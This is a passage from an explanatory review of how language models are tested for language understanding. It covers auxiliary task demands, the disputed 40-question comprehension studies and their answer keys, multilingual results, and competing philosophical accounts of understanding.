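Those items were new, but their format was familiar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models rival people on inference tests that resemble their training material but quickly get worse on tests that don't. It takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. Both findings can be true, since a new sentence about a familiar kind of situation departs less from the training material than a new kind of inference does. The premise therefore has to include how new the items are.

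A test also has to cover different uses of the same concept. Teachers usually assume that a student who correctly answers a few key questions about a concept can apply it elsewhere. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for models, which can answer such questions correctly without grasping the concept. A test made up only of definitions would miss, for example, a model that explains perfectly what "let alone" means but chooses the wrong continuation for "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

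No further score can establish the last premise, because it depends on what "understanding" means.

### From a low score to a lack of understanding

The opposite argument has its own premises:

1. The model answered many items incorrectly.
2. The answer key is right.
3. The readout and the scoring captured the model's answers.
4. The items demanded little besides the ability in question.
5. A model that had the ability would therefore have done better.

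The last step is doubtful because of the distinction between competence and performance, which Hu and Levy applied to string probabilities. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that the distinction applies to success as well as failure, and that researchers can learn little from either until they can describe the processes inside the model. She accepts that this is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people. But she is asking whether language models can serve as scientific models of the human mind. Someone who only wants to know whether a system will read a contract correctly can learn a good deal from its answers alone.

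A model can score low for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. The GPT models did poorly on the faux pas test because they avoided committing to a conclusion, although they could draw the inference. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined the n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory. The model must compare each item in a sequence with the one a set number of steps earlier. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, failed because it did not understand the task, so its score was weak evidence about its memory.

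### Demands that hide an ability

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows an idea from developmental psychology. Infants aged six to nine months can't yet talk, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Speech would be an auxiliary task demand in that test, meaning a difficulty unrelated to the ability being measured. Removing such a demand is different from making the test easier. For example, replacing an arithmetic word problem with a plain sum removes the demand on reading, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic itself easier.

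Hu and Frank gave 13 open base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of four tasks:

| Task | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of set answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
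| Finding the grammatical sentence | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

They expected the less demanding version to help small models most. For the tasks scored by accuracy, they measured the difference in log-odds:

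demand gap = log-odds of a right answer in the easier format − log-odds in the harder format

Suppose a small model scores 70% in the less demanding format and 50% in the other. Its gap is 0.85 − 0 = 0.85. If a large model scores 90% and 85%, its gap is 2.20 − 1.73 = 0.47. The gap shrank significantly with model size on every task except the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. It also shrank during the training of OLMo 7B on the two tasks that Hu and Frank tracked, so the less demanding format revealed abilities earlier in training.

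Guessing may account for part of the gap on the first two tasks. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% in both versions. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a demand is informal, and they tried only one prompt for each task that asked the model about language. Still, a low score in a demanding format is weaker evidence of a missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

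Extra demands can affect newer models too. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =...". In the full sentence, the cocktail absurdly blended the bartender, and the models had to answer who blended whom. When GPT-4o also had to solve the sums, it more often gave the sensible reading instead of the one the grammar requires. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini shifted the same way but stayed close to 100% accuracy. For four other models, including GPT-4.1, the sums lowered accuracy even when the models were told to ignore them.

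People showed a similar pattern. When they also had to solve sums, their accuracy fell from 92% to 75% on the absurd sentences and from 95% to 82% on the sensible ones. These figures are rough because only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for inclusion. Nobody would conclude from these errors that the participants had lost their grasp of English grammar, and the same caution applies to a model that makes the same mistake under the same load.

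### A dispute over 40 questions

The hardest case for both arguments began with a test of grammar. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* reported in 2023 that models were barely better than chance at judging whether sentences were grammatical, kept changing their answers and tended to answer Yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues re-examined the sentences using string probabilities and concluded that the models agreed with people on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models.

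Dentella, Günther and Leivada developed the objection in another paper, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024). They argue that measuring probabilities "is not a language task" because it produces numbers that people must then translate into claims about language. They also found that GPT-4 judged grammar more accurately than people (80% vs. 76%) but changed its answer between repetitions slightly more often (12.5% vs. 9.6% of the time).

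In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked simple questions about short texts instead of asking for grammar judgements. One item pairs the text "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" with the question of whether Mary deceived Lucy. The 40 items use common verbs and proper names, with no negation or pronouns, and the right answer to half of them is Yes. Seven models answered each question three times with no limit on length and three times with an instruction to use one word. The 400 human participants each answered half the questions, also three times.

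Dentella and colleagues found that the models' accuracy, taken together, was indistinguishable from chance. GPT-4 did best with 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon each got 66%. People were more accurate and changed their answers less often. The study also compared the best model with the best people, and found that GPT-4 made mistakes while 51 people made none. That comparison is harsh, because the other 87% of participants made mistakes too.

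Dentella and colleagues also point to errors that they consider distinctly non-human. Asked whether Franck was read to in "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini answered that there wasn't enough information to tell, partly because the sentence didn't include what John was reading. They attribute people's mistakes to distraction or limited memory, and note that people can correct them on reflection. They see no equally simple explanation for the models' errors, and conclude that the models lack "a real understanding of language".

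Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, challenged this conclusion by giving the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and the question together, as in the original study. The others saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The final version of the paper, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, adds GPT-5. The table gives accuracy on one-word answers:

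| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90 |
| New participants, able to reread | 85.2 |
| New participants, unable to reread | 73.0 |
| Falcon 180B | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 81 |
| o1-mini (reasons first) | 100 |
| GPT-5 (reasons first) | 100 |

Rakshit and colleagues consider the version without rereading the better comparison, because people normally hear a sentence once and searching a text for an answer is more like solving a puzzle than comprehending language. In that version, Falcon and GPT-4 beat people. But a model has the whole text available when it answers, as they acknowledge, so people who can reread are in the more similar position. People who could reread still beat every model from the original study, though they led GPT-4 by only about four points, or less than two questions out of 40.

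The new participants also did worse than the original ones under the same conditions. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks included in the original figure, but Dentella and colleagues say they left these checks out. The disagreement hardly matters, because including checks that made up 5% of the trials would raise 85.2% only to 85.9%.

The perfect scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 weaken the original argument more. If people's errors don't count against their competence because people can correct them on reflection, models that get everything right after reasoning should be judged by the same standard. The results can't show that the older models had this ability, since o1-mini and GPT-5 are different models, but they do refute the general claim that language models can't answer such questions.

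### Disputed answers and unstable ones

The next criticism concerned the answer key. In one item, Mary kisses two people, and the question is whether Mary was kissed "in this context". The keyed answer is No, although kissing is often mutual. Two in five questions concern actions that people tend to return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Dentella and colleagues had noted that some readers would answer Yes for this reason. People did worse on these questions in both studies, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. This counts against the idea that the errors are distinctly non-human, though it doesn't explain Gemini's confusion about Franck.

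Rakshit and colleagues also compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to the right and wrong labels. The right label was more probable for all 40 questions, even though only 66% of the model's written answers had been correct. Users of the chatbot would have seen only the written answers, so the two sides are partly measuring different things.

The marking of the longer answers was also disputed. In the 2025 preprint, two coders judged that 25% of the answers had received an ungenerous or incorrect mark. The original coders had marked one reply wrong although it correctly said "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly". Another reply said that the text didn't reveal whether Molly had hugged John, when the expected answer was No. The original coders marked that reply wrong as well, despite their stated rule of accepting indirect answers that contained no clear error.

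The final paper replaced that estimate with a larger survey, in which 350 people judged the 840 longer answers. A mark counted as overturned if at least 80% of an answer's judges disagreed with it. The judges accepted 191 answers that the original coders had marked wrong and rejected 54 that the coders had marked right. Making these changes would raise the models' accuracy on longer answers by about 16 percentage points. By the same 80% standard, the judges confirmed the original mark for only 32.7% of answers. About 38% had no clear verdict either way, so the true accuracy on longer answers is uncertain.

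Stability is harder to compare between people and models. Rakshit and colleagues decline to do so because a person's consistency depends on fatigue and motivation, while a model's depends largely on a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Repeating a question in the same conversation may also lead a model to change its answer, because the repetition can imply that the first answer was wrong.

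### The same questions in 12 languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, translated the 40 questions into 11 more languages and gave them to 480 people and three models. Two of the researchers, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, had worked on the original study. The table shows estimated accuracy in per cent for five of the languages:

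| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did significantly better than the models in all but two of the 36 comparisons, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. The study doesn't address the objection about rereading, and it counts replies such as "unclear" as wrong. Its figures come from a statistical model, so they aren't directly comparable with the raw percentages in the earlier studies.

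The stability results weaken part of the original case. GPT-4o was less stable than people in most languages, but Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine of the 12 and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. DeepSeek-V3's seven included Japanese, where it was right only about half the time. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence of understanding on their own, and may come from a fixed preference for one label.

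The study's most telling result is how much GPT-4o's accuracy varied between languages. It fell from 94% in Spanish to 59% in Japanese, while people's accuracy varied by only four points. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may matter, along with the amount of training text for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o may have understood the Spanish sentences despite its failure in Japanese, but its success in Spanish can't support a claim that it understands language in general. To be defensible, a claim of understanding has to be limited to a particular language and type of sentence.

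### Three accounts of understanding

Even if researchers agreed about the scores, they would still disagree about whether the models understand. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) present a sceptical case and a set of replies. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what understanding is.

According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes from its role in thought and its relations to other words, so understanding a word means drawing the right inferences with it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended a similar view of language models in 2022, and Pavlick treats it as a serious option. She notes that "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is meaningful even though nobody can point to the baby. On this view, someone who knows what follows from "managed to" and "failed to" knows most of what these phrases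 mean.

Text-only tests suit this account best, since they measure inferences from one sentence to another. Their support is still incomplete, because two systems can reach the same answers through different internal computations, and Pavlick argues that what matters is how those computations connect a system's inputs to its outputs.

Supporters of this account must also decide which inferences are the right ones. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on conditional sentences in four languages. In one item, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50. Strict logic leaves this open, because Paul might have earned the money another way, but the expected answer is No,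 since people usually take "if" here to mean "only if". The researchers, again including Günther and Leivada, conclude that models interpret literal meaning accurately but don't add the implied meaning that people do.

That is a more favorable result than the one in the study of 40 questions, but the two tests reward opposite habits. Models lost marks on one test for going beyond the literal meaning, by inferring that Mary's kiss was returned, and on the other for sticking to it, by not inferring that Paul went unpaid. A low score on either test may show only that the model's standard for what a sentence implies differs from the one used in scoring.

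A second account requires stable and systematic use. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks on this basis in 1988, saying that the ability to understand one sentence is connected to the ability to understand others made of the same parts. Anyone who understands "Jo loves Sam" also understands "Sam loves Jo". Dentella and colleagues apply a similar standard when they require answers to be accurate, consistent and general across contexts.

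Text-only tests can give good evidence for or against this kind of understanding if they swap names, reword questions and reuse the same verbs in new sentences. The uneven results across languages are evidence against it, at least for the three models in that study. But the strict version also requires the system to use the same internal representation of "Jo" in both sentences, and answers alone can't show whether it does.

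To support a claim of understanding, researchers have to look inside the model. Pavlick describes work from her laboratory on image classifiers that learned invented categories such as "dax" and "wix". The classifiers represented a circle the same way in both categories, and the researchers could remove information about shape without disturbing information about layout. In language models, other researchers changed the internal representation of Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his achievements changed to match. As of 2023, Pavlick knew of no comparable evidence for logical inference, which many tests of interpretation depend on.

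The third account requires a connection to something outside language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning links words to what a speaker intends to communicate, and that a system trained only on text can't learn this link even in principle. *The Singleton Fallacy*, which criticises such arguments, quotes Bender and Koller's definition of understanding as recovering a speaker's intent from an expression. John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 made the related point that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding.

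Pavlick separates the demand for communicative intent from the demand for contact with the world. She replies to the first that people also use symbols privately, for example in a notation invented to solve a problem. She answers the second with the example of her grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who have never met her can still refer to her because they got the name from someone who has. By the same reasoning, a model that learns from human writing could inherit the reference of its words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes the related position that any link between a model and the world arises because people's use of words to refer to things has left patterns in text.

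Some evidence suggests that these patterns are rich. Pavlick and a colleague gave language models examples of colour names matched to points in a colour space. The examples covered the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red. The largest models could then name distant colours such as navy, with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. This supports the claim that relations between a model's words mirror relations between things, which is weaker than the claim that its words refer to those things.

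A text-only test can't establish the stronger claim, because both the question and the answer are text. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument can dismiss a perfect score, but then can't count low scores as evidence either. Dentella and colleagues cite both Bender and Koller's argument and the models' mistakes. But if training on text rules out understanding in principle, neither wrong answers to 40 questions nor o1-mini's perfect score affects the case.
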